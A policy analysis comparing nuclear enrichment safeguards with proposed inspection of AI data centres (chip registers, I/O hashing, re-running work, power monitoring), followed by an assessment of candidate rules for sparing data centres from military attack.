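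A whole cluster would take longer, because the operator would have to move customers elsewhere, load the training data and get thousands of chips working together. If the fast links were already in place, the work would be mostly software and scheduling, and would probably take hours or days. If the operator had built the site only for inference, without those links, it would have to install new cables and switches, which could take weeks or months. DiLoCo and similar methods might let the operator start training sooner, with some loss of efficiency.

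Building a new site takes much longer than switching an existing one between training and inference. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, and satellites can observe most of the construction. A rival would therefore have plenty of warning that a very large AI site was being built, but perhaps none that an existing one had switched.

An outsider might notice little if a cluster such as Colossus 1, in Memphis, switched from training to inference. The Federation of American Scientists described it as one of the world's largest operating AI training clusters, based on what was known in late 2025. By June 2026, Epoch AI listed its user as Anthropic, a competitor of the company that built it. It is unclear from the listing whether Anthropic trains models there or serves customers, and the site's chillers would look the same in either case.

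## Could inspection do for data centres what safeguards do for enrichment plants?

An enrichment plant is the closest nuclear equivalent of a data centre that could train a frontier model, because the same machines can do both the acceptable work and the feared work. Safeguards manage this by tracking the uranium. A data centre holds nothing comparable, so an inspector would have to track chips, records and electricity instead. By late 2026 engineers had tested parts of such an inspection system, but nobody had shown that a complete one would catch a government trying to cheat.

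### From reactor fuel to bomb material

Only 0.711 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the slightly lighter uranium-235, and a plant links many centrifuges because each one enriches the gas very little. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU).

The plant turns its feed into an enriched product and a depleted remainder called tails. No uranium disappears on the way, so, as Energy Education's *Separative work unit* explains, the mass of feed (F) for a given mass of product (P) depends only on the share of uranium-235 (x) in the feed, product and tails:

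F = P × (x_P − x_T) ÷ (x_F − x_T)

The mass of tails (T) is F − P. The separative work is:

SWU = P × V(x_P) + T × V(x_T) − F × V(x_F)

*Nuclear Fuel Enrichment Basilar Concepts* (Grasso, 2007) gives the "value function" V as V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) ÷ x). It is zero for an even mixture of the two kinds of uranium and grows as the share of either kind rises above half.

Suppose the tails contain 0.3 per cent uranium-235. One kilogram of uranium at 90 per cent then takes 218.25 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 217.25 kilograms of tails, so the work is:

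1 × 1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU

The same formula gives the work behind the intermediate material that the plant would need for that kilogram.

| Enrichment | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90 per cent | Work already done | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711 per cent (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0 per cent |
| 4 per cent (reactor fuel) | 24 kg | 128 SWU | 66 per cent |
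| 60 per cent | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98 per cent |
| 90 per cent (weapons) | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100 per cent |

A country with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done two-thirds of the work of making bomb material. At 60 per cent enrichment, the level Iran reached, fewer than 5 of the 193 units of work remain. The early stages take the most work because the plant has to process much more material.

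### How safeguards cope

Inspectors cannot remove a plant's ability to enrich uranium further, so they monitor the uranium. They weigh and sample it to check what the government has declared. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record activity around it. Inspectors also take environmental samples, which can contain traces of uranium more enriched than declared.

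The agency judges missing uranium against a fixed "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets this at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. At 4 per cent enrichment, a significant quantity is nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium, which would be hard to remove unnoticed.

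The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming the state had already built and tested everything else. The estimate is seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for highly enriched uranium in a chemical compound, and three to twelve months for reactor fuel. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that inspectors should aim to detect a diversion in roughly the same time, so the material that can be converted fastest needs the most frequent checks.

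All this gives other governments a warning, and some time to respond. It gives the plant no immunity, as the bombing of Natanz showed.

### What an inspector could measure in a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* splits verification into checking that declared work matches the operator's description and checking that nobody is doing undeclared work at known or hidden sites. Each of the main proposals covers part of this.

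| Proposal | What it would show | How far it has got | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who holds AI chips and where | Draft treaty text | National computing capacity, including military capacity |
| Limits on links between chips | That a site is badly suited to large training runs | Mainly on paper | The site's network layout |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | Whether the operator has changed its records | Published design | Very little, if only fingerprints leave the site |
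| Re-running samples of work | Whether declared work really ran | Pilot on one rack under way | Models, code and data, inside a sealed facility |
| Power monitoring | The kind of work, and roughly how much | Single-chip tests and simulated sites | When and how hard a developer is working |
| AI inspector | Whether the site complies | Speculative | Only a verdict, in principle |

#### Chips and the links between them

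A chip register, like a count of centrifuges, limits what a country could do but doesn't show what it is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips on the grounds that rogue data centres are difficult to detect. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes registers and would pass all the information, unfiltered, to separate American and Chinese verification teams.

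The other methods depend on a register, because even perfect monitoring of one site proves little if the government has a secret second site. But a complete register would have to include chips at intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories. Governments would want to exempt those facilities, and a government that wanted to cheat could then put its chips there.

Limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips would make a site hard to convert to frontier training. Inspectors would install networking equipment that enforces the limit. Each group could still run a model for customers, but the whole site could not easily train one large model. This comes closest to a physical barrier between commercial AI and frontier training. It would be less effective against training methods that need little communication between groups, and it would not stop a developer from using models running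 at the site to help build the next one.

#### Records and re-running

Other proposals would require operators to keep records they cannot later rewrite. These proposals rely on hashes, short codes that a program computes from data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and hash all the data that passed through. The inspector would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. Later, the inspector would choose hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility. The operator could also check that the device sent only hashes.

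A small sample can be enough. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If inspectors check 3,200 records at random and one record in a thousand is false, they have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handles. If one in ten thousand is false, the chance falls to about 27 per cent. The method is therefore better at detecting a large undeclared programme than a small one.

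The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building by cable, but it would not prevent the work itself. Guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried a model out on a storage drive. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

A matching hash shows that the operator has kept the original record, but not that the record describes what the chips did. To check the record's accuracy, inspectors could rerun a sample of the work and compare the results. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes doing this in a sealed facility that would disclose only what both governments had agreed to. The draft argues that the system should cost less than 10 per cent of the value of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less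 than 1 per cent.

Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hawkeye* that AI chips can produce slightly different results from the same correct calculation, so an honest re-run may not match the original exactly. Operators could turn off the features that cause this, or inspectors could accept small differences, although any tolerance leaves some room for cheating.

According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the company is building a pilot re-running system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, and one rack is far smaller than a site with hundreds of thousands of chips. But a team paid to defeat verification methods should provide better evidence than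 a demonstration would.

#### Power readings

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) noted that nobody had systematically tested methods of classifying AI work against operators trying to fool them. Gargiulo and Kulp have since begun such tests, trying four kinds of disguise on a single chip. Their improved detector caught at least 98 per cent of the disguised training, and the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

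Kimpson and colleagues found something similar for a simulated meter on a whole site. The best disguise often worked over five minutes, but a day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small training tests, that disguise also required between two and nearly four times the normal computing to get the same result, so inspection could discourage cheating without making it impossible.

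False alarms would be a bigger problem in a large data centre than in the laboratory. Kimpson's single-chip monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but inspectors would still have to look for patterns across many chips. The monitor must also start with an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss training without any sign that it has failed.

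Measuring the amount of work is harder. In a separate study, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation a power meter might miss. The worst case was 116 per cent of the machine's capacity for declared work, so the readings ruled out almost nothing. With extra restrictions, including inspectors re-running the declared work, the worst case fell to 5.9 per cent.

That is a large improvement, but 5.9 per cent of a very large site is still a lot of computing. On a million chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, it would come to at most about 4.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough for a training run that would have been close to the frontier in 2025. This estimate assumes that a result from individual chips holds for a whole site. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large plants, where a small percentage error in measuring tonnes of material can exceed a significant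 quantity.

#### AI inspectors

A human inspector who reads a developer's code cannot forget it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could instead examine code and commands on site, then report only whether the facility was creating a destabilizing model. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) sets out what such a system would need. The model must keep nothing from what it reads, its answers must be limited to those both sides approved in advance, and both sides must be able to confirm that the correct model received the correct instructions. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running the model inside secure hardware that protects the computation from outsiders and provides evidence of what ran.

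Some of the supporting technology works today. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data. But Harack doubts that current secure hardware could withstand attacks by the United States or China, because its designers did not have such attackers in mind. The proposed alternative is a neutral data centre that both governments would oversee.

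Even with perfect secrecy, a verdict would be only as reliable as the model that gave it. Each government would suspect a model that the other had built, and an operator might find ways to mislead it. A government told only that its rival had failed could not check for a mistake or show anyone the evidence. That is far too little information when the consequence might be an air strike. An AI inspector would be more useful for deciding where people should look next.

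#### How ready is all this?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) had found that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control had overcome. Both judgements depend on preparation that has only just begun. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that operators will be able to get round the technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence need less preparation, but their effectiveness would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal those people were.

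### How do the two cases compare?

Uranium has mass and cannot be copied, so an inspector who misses a month at an enrichment plant can come back and weigh what is there. Computation leaves nothing to weigh, so an inspector at a data centre has to watch it happen or rely on records, and the owner can copy a finished model any number of times. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked identical from the outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could measure a physical difference between their warheads, but no comparable measurement shows whether a model is dangerous.

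Nuclear safeguards also have an agreed danger level, the significant quantity, which is based on the physics of bombs, and that physics hasn't changed. The nearest AI equivalent was a threshold in a 2023 US executive order, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government revoked the order in January 2025. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that better training methods can make a model dangerous below any given threshold, and that a finished model can gain abilities by doing more computation when it answers. Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but each time the parties would have to agree on a danger that none of them could measure.

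AI compares better on time to react, at least for the largest models. A training run as big as the largest of late 2026 would probably occupy a million of the example's chips for nearly five months, and a working monitor would detect it within days. But if the same site stopped serving customers, it could finish a run close to the 2025 frontier in about nine days, similar to the seven to ten days that the IAEA allows for highly enriched uranium metal. A state that has diverted uranium also still has to build a bomb, whereas a developer can copy a trained model within hours. As Daley argues, a system that detects a run only after the model has been copied provides information too late to serve as a warning.

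Willingness to admit inspectors may be the hardest condition to meet. The NPT requires full inspection only of members without nuclear weapons. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, accept safeguards only at selected facilities. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that these states can also withdraw material from inspection. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would have to open their most valuable industrial sites on stricter terms than they accept for their reactors and enrichment plants.

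Countries would have good reasons to hesitate before letting inspectors into their data centres. Daley warns that even limited compliance data could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing is. Better analysis increases this risk, because the tools that detect a forbidden run can also extract more secrets from the same data. Access that shows a rival what a data centre does would also help that rival plan an attack on it. Fear of espionage was one obstacle to a complete nuclear test ban in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. That year's treaty left out underground tests, because a ban on them would have needed inspections.

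Inspecting data centres has attracted some interest. In July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Daley recommends joint technical tests before governments settle into fixed positions. Scientists ran such tests for the treaty that later banned all nuclear tests, and that work took two decades. AMC Insights (2026) estimates that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods. Inspectors would also be hard to recruit, because international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior frontier AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

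## Which dividing line, if any, could states use for AI facilities?

States could apply a rule based on named sites or on size much more easily than one that separates inference from training. But a list of sites could also protect military work and frontier training done there, and a size limit would leave out some mainly commercial sites. None of six candidate rules would reliably protect commercial AI while excluding both frontier training and military computing.

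Suppose a campus of ten identical halls holds a million AI chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second. Seventy per cent of the computing serves commercial customers, 20 per cent trains new models, and 10 per cent runs an army's targeting system. The operator's software spreads all three workloads across all ten halls.

The campus uses 200,000 of its chips for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could do about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, roughly an eighth of the compute used in the largest training runs of late 2026. If the operator moved every chip to training, the campus could match those runs in under five months. Whether the campus counts as a frontier training cluster therefore depends on whether a rule is based on how the chips are currently used or on their total training capacity.

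The table shows how each rule would treat this campus and how well the rule does on four tests. "Excluded" means the campus gets no special protection, but the ordinary law of war would still apply.

| Rule | The mixed campus | Can an attacker apply it? | Does it survive a change of use? | Does it tempt owners to hide work? | Would the leading AI states gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect inference, exclude training | Excluded if any training counts, protected if the main use counts | No | No | Yes, training | Unlikely |
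| Exclude sites above 500,000 chips | Excluded | Roughly, from satellite images | Yes | Less, but they may split sites | China more than the United States |
| Protect sites with no military customers | Excluded | Rarely | No | Yes, military work | Only after moving military work |
| Protect sites that accept inspection | Protected if inspectors need only be let in | Yes, from a public register | Only while inspectors have access | Yes, unless inspection is very good | Doubtful, because of secrets |
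| Protect every site on an exchanged list | Protected if listed | Yes | Yes | They would not need to hide it | Possibly |
| Protect all data centres | Protected | Mostly | Yes | They would not need to hide it | Commercially yes, militarily no |

### Rules about what the chips are doing

A rule that protected inference and excluded training would come closest to the distinction that "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, calls for. The rule's drafters would first have to decide how much training the mixed campus could do before it lost protection. If any training removed protection, commercial customers' services would lose it because of work those customers had nothing to do with. If only the main use counted, the owner could raise the training share to 49 per cent and keep the campus protected.

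The army's targeting system runs a finished model, which is inference. A rule based only on the type of computation would therefore class the campus as 80 per cent inference and count the targeting system towards its protection.

An attacker would also need to know the mix at the time of the attack, which satellite images can't show and the operator could change within days. A government ahead in training would have little reason to sign, because the rule would leave its most valuable sites unprotected. A government behind in training might like the rule for the same reason, but it would have to give up the exclusion if it caught up.

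Protecting only sites with no military customers would exclude the campus because of the 10 per cent. Yet it would protect a much larger campus that trained a frontier model for civilians, so it would not address a government's worries about superintelligence. It would also set a stricter condition for protection than existing law, under which a military customer affects a site's protection only if the customer's work contributes effectively to military action.

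Attackers often could not apply this rule either, because operators do not disclose what they host. An army could also rent capacity through a contractor, so even the operator might not know the final customer.

The United States and China would have to rearrange a lot of military computing before their large commercial sites qualified for protection. In December 2022, the Pentagon awarded its main cloud contract to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) reports that the Chinese government plans, under a 2024 initiative, more than 300 new data centres that explicitly combine commercial and defence functions.

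### A limit on size

A limit of 500,000 chips would exclude the campus whatever software it was running, which is the rule's main advantage. An attacker could also estimate the number of chips from outside. Epoch AI's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so a site at the limit might appear to have between about 360,000 and 700,000 chips. A site with a million would probably still appear to be over the limit.

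The limit would also remove protection from the 700,000 chips that serve customers. Raising it would protect more commercial sites, but also more sites that could train frontier models. Even a site just under the limit could complete one of the largest training runs of late 2026 in about 290 days if it did nothing else.

An owner could get round the 500,000-chip limit by building two campuses of 499,000 chips and connecting them with fast fibre, though this would be less efficient. The limit would also go out of date quickly. At the rate the largest sites are growing, 500,000 chips might be normal within a few years for a site that only serves customers.

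The United States would probably object to any limit near the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, because all four sites that Epoch AI had found above that size in June 2026 were American. China would give up less, at least until it built sites that large. The two governments might agree on a higher limit that neither had reached, but that limit would have no immediate effect on the clusters they fear.

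### Inspection

Inspectors can check which side of a dividing line a site is on, but states would still have to agree on the line. If accepting inspectors were enough to earn protection, a campus could qualify while still running a targeting system. To prevent this, the rule would have to state what inspectors must confirm, such as that the site does no military work or that it hosts no large training runs.

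Inspectors would also be least likely to have access during a war, when the rule mattered most. A site might pass inspection and then change its use after the fighting had forced the inspectors out. Drafters could make protection expire a few weeks after the last visit, but an enemy could then bomb the surrounding area until the inspectors left, wait for the protection to expire and attack the site. The strikes on Iran's enrichment plants show how easily an attack can disrupt inspections.

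Inspection might still suit a country that hosts data centres for others and wants to reassure its neighbours. The leading AI states would have more secrets to lose, and inspected nuclear sites have not been safe enough from attack to make the protection seem worth that loss.

### Lists and blanket protection

An exchanged list is the simplest rule for an attacker to follow, because the attacker needs only the coordinates. It would protect the whole campus, even if the operator changed the mix of work there every day. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites for 35 years without agreeing on what any site is for.

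Bilateral deals may also be easier to reach than a treaty open to everyone. Mayhew considers a stronger multilateral ban on nuclear attacks unlikely in the current political climate and suggests bilateral or regional arrangements in the meantime. The Carnegie Endowment mentions a similar 2023 proposal for cyberspace from the German Council on Foreign Relations, in which pairs of states would declare that they would not conduct cyber operations against selected critical infrastructure.

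An army can use a data centre to fight a war that is already under way, whereas an enrichment plant has no such immediate use. If India bombed a Pakistani enrichment plant, it might reduce the number of warheads Pakistan had in future, but it would not stop an air raid the next day. Destroying a data centre that was directing the raid might stop it. A government could therefore keep a promise not to attack nuclear sites through a short war and still be strongly tempted to break the same promise about data centres.

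Lists also work best when each country's important sites are on its own territory. The Israeli military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, according to Just Security. A list that Israel exchanged with an enemy might not include a Dutch site, and the Netherlands would want a say if it did. UNIDIR warns that armed forces may depend on data centres spread across neutral countries, and that this could lead to attacks far from the fighting.

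The United States and China have less of this problem. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* expects most of their data centres to be at home, where their location gives them some protection. That makes a list of protected facilities easier to draw up but less valuable, since each side already has other reasons not to bomb the other's homeland. The list would mainly reassure a government that feared a MAIM-style strike, and it would put a government that wanted to threaten one at a disadvantage.

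Protecting every data centre would remove the need for a list, but states would have to agree on what counts as a data centre. An army could claim that the server room in its headquarters is one. A campus that mixes civilian and military computing would be protected in full, including any targeting system it hosts, so armies would have a good reason to move their most important computing into similar buildings.

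States agreed to protect reactors, even those that are military objectives, because of the radiation hazard. Data centres have no such hazard, so an enemy would want an exception for military use. A broad exception would turn this rule into the rule about military customers, and it would be just as hard to find out who those customers are.

The United States would gain the most commercially from blanket protection, because it has about 45 per cent of the world's data centres. But it could not attack a Chinese cluster that it believed was about to produce superintelligence, or Chinese data centres that were helping to sink American ships.

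### Does dual use defeat every line?

One argument against a dividing line based on what a facility is used for is that the same chips can serve a bank, train a model or select targets. An accurate inspection report might therefore be out of date within a week. ICT4Peace explains that cloud companies can also move work between locations according to demand, and that neither attackers nor independent observers can easily follow it.

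A rule protecting dual-use data centres could destroy the restraint it was meant to create. If enemies did leave protected data centres alone, an army would have no safer place for its computers. More reliable protection would attract more military work, and enemies would eventually stop honouring the rule.

Armies and civilians already have other reasons to share sites. In *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, Abuwasel (2026) points to laws that require certain government data to stay in the country. Defence contractors, accountants and logistics firms that want government contracts must then host their data locally too, which pushes civilian and official work into the same few sites.

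States could not classify every facility even if they knew exactly what work each one did. Suppose that coding agents helping the developer build its next model account for a seventh of the campus's commercial inference, or 10 per cent of the campus's total capacity. Training uses only 20 per cent of the capacity, but 30 per cent contributes to new models. If the developer plans to sell the next model to both shops and armies, the model also has both civilian and military purposes.

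Abuwasel also draws a parallel with the Spanish-American War of 1898, when the US Navy cut undersea telegraph cables belonging to a British company whose contracts required it to carry official Spanish messages. In 1923 an arbitration tribunal ruled that the United States owed the company no compensation. Abuwasel concludes that the owners of data centres damaged in 2026 are unlikely to win compensation from the states that attacked them, and that armies inevitably attack private technology once other armies use it.

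The ruling supports the point about compensation better than the point about inevitability. It also came more than 50 years before Additional Protocol I set out the current test for military objectives, so it does not show that an attacker may treat a shared data centre as a target today.

#### The law already deals with mixed objects

Defenders of a line can reply that the law of war already requires attackers to weigh the harm to civilians when they target bridges, railways and power stations that serve both armies and civilians. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) applies this requirement to technology companies' infrastructure, and includes harm to people who rely on it for essential services.

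This is a good reply, but the weighing starts only once a site counts as a military objective, and the percentage of chips in military use doesn't decide the result. A targeting system on 10 per cent of the chips might be valuable enough to justify considerable harm in destroying it, while an army's archive on 50 per cent might not be. In the American and Israeli view, damage to civilian servers in the same building would not count in the weighing.

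The legal test is also poorly suited to concerns about frontier AI. It is based on how much a site helps an army, so it gives no reason to treat a civilian training run as more dangerous than a civilian chatbot.

#### A list does not require anyone to judge a site's purpose

The dual-use argument is much weaker against a list of named facilities. If two governments agree to spare a named campus, the agreement applies whatever its chips are used for, so an operator can't break it by changing what the chips run. The drawback is that the list protects everything on the campus.

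Rival governments could negotiate over which sites the norm covers, without having to define frontier training. One government might agree to a list of commercial sites only if the list left out the largest clusters, and it could set a size limit for every listed site. Both conditions would be fairly easy to check from outside the sites.

This combination seems more practical than any of the six rules alone, but a developer could still spread a training run over several listed sites, and an army could still move its targeting system into one. The parties could ban military work at listed sites, but they would then need to find out whether it was happening. The combination would therefore deal with the size of a cluster better than with who uses it.

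#### Operators can separate the work

When an operator spreads commercial inference, training and army work across all ten halls of a campus, each hall contains part of the army's targeting system and could be a military objective. If the operator instead puts commercial inference in seven halls, training in two and the army's work in one, only the army's hall is a military objective, assuming the training is for civilian customers. The operator can therefore cut the number of halls that an enemy could lawfully target from ten to one without a new treaty.

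Separating military from civilian computing has worked at least once. Just Security credits South Korea's dedicated defence data centre with keeping civilian data and services unaffected when North Korea attacked the centre in 2017. Operators can also cut off a military customer, at least in part, as Microsoft did in September 2025 when it disabled some of the cloud and AI services that an Israeli intelligence unit was using.

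Special protection that covered the nine civilian halls but not the tenth could give operators a further reason to separate the work. They could advertise safer buildings to customers and perhaps pay less for insurance. The army would bear most of the burden, because it would lose cheap access to shared machines and its enemy would know which hall to hit. A government that valued its army's convenience more than its companies' safety would probably not pursue separation. Companies would also lose interest if enemies bombed the civilian halls anyway.

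Separation also works better for military computing than for training. An army can use its own building for years, and the building's guards and contracts may reveal that the military uses it. But the two training halls look like the seven inference halls, and the operator could switch training and inference between halls over a weekend without moving any chips.

Because AI chips are dual-use, a line that depends on what they are doing at the moment works only if inspectors are there to check. Dual use is much less of a problem for a line based on named sites or sites of a certain size. However, those lines only partly match the distinction that matters to states that want to exclude frontier training.

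### Who has proposed protecting data centres?

Most proposals since March 2026 would keep military work away from civilian data centres or defend the buildings better. None of the following proposals distinguishes training from inference.

SMEX takes the broadest position, that data centres should never be lawful targets. Its executive director, Mohamad Najem, compares them with the electric grid and sewage systems. The comparison shows why civilians need them but doesn't support complete immunity, because parts of an electric grid can become military objectives when they supply an army. SMEX also calls for a "clear firewall" between military and civilian uses, through government regulation and operators' own policies. SMEX's proposals would cover every data centre, including those that train frontier models.

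UNIDIR recommends using the UN's new Global Mechanism, a forum on information technology and international security, to discuss protecting dual-use infrastructure. It does not propose a protected class of facilities. It is also working with the UN human rights office on voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI.

ICT4Peace wants governments to separate military and civilian cloud systems as far as feasible, and to strictly isolate military data and models where full separation isn't possible. It also proposes talks among governments, companies and civil society on how the law applies to military AI in private clouds. The talks would be modelled on the Montreux Document, a 2008 text on states' legal duties when they hire private military companies. That document created no new law, so a similar one for data centres would probably clarify the current rules without granting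 special protection.

*Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (Desmarais, 2026) quotes James Shires, co-director of the British think tank Virtual Routes, who sees two ways to reduce the threat to data centres, agreements that make attacks illegal and better defences. Shires thinks agreements are "unlikely" if opponents are willing to attack critical infrastructure, and suggests extending national air defences to cover data centres or placing interceptors near them.

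Shires is probably right about an enemy already fighting an all-out war. But India and Pakistan made their pact in peacetime, when each was still willing to threaten much else the other valued. An agreement on data centres would also be more plausible before a war than during one.

Some lawyers and analysts believe that existing law prohibited the March strikes. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Desmarais that the Amazon sites were very likely purely civilian and that attacking them was therefore unlawful. Moffet and Travers call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. If they are right, Iran's failure to obey existing law was a bigger problem for the Gulf sites than the lack of a new rule.

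In a March CSIS commentary, Emily Harding favours deterrence, recommending that the United States treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country and respond to the first one with "decisive force". Harding would leave the list of companies vague so that the threat covered more of them without limiting the government's options. This is the opposite of the India-Pakistan approach, which depends on naming the sites.

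The CSIS proposal would also protect sites according to who owned them, so it could cover an American company's training cluster but not a Gulf hospital's own data centre. Iran used much the same criterion to choose its targets, listing American companies. In November, CSIS was still urging policymakers to consider how to protect the physical infrastructure (Rajic, 2026, *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*).

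Legislators and governments have concentrated on protecting data centres in their own countries. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that experts urged a US House subcommittee to support more federal action to prevent attacks on data centres. The United Kingdom and other countries were considering new cybersecurity requirements for them. Measures like these might make an attack harder, but they do not commit foreign governments to refrain from one.

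At the Global Mechanism's first substantive session in July 2026, the ICRC asked states to agree on the risks of using civilian data centres for military purposes and to find practical ways to protect civilian infrastructure (ICRC, *Global Mechanism on ICTs*, 2026). In a working paper that month, it suggested separating military and civilian infrastructure, physically or technically, as far as feasible. The ICRC did not ask states in either text to ban attacks on data centres as a class.

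The official text behind that work is a resolution on digital operations in war, which the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted in October 2024 with all states taking part. It affirms that the law of war protects civilians and civilian objects against the risks of such operations. According to the conference, the resolution led to further talks under an initiative that Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa had launched with the International Committee of the Red Cross. The six founding states include China but not the United States.

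Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico and Switzerland chair the talks on digital technology, and more than 100 states and other participants have contributed. In July the ICRC described the guidance from these talks as forthcoming. The initiative's founders have invited governments to a conference on the laws of war in Jordan on 7 December 2026, according to the ICRC's *Joint statement on the Global Initiative to galvanize political commitment* (2026). The talks are about digital operations, so the guidance may do little to settle when a state can attack a data centre with a drone.
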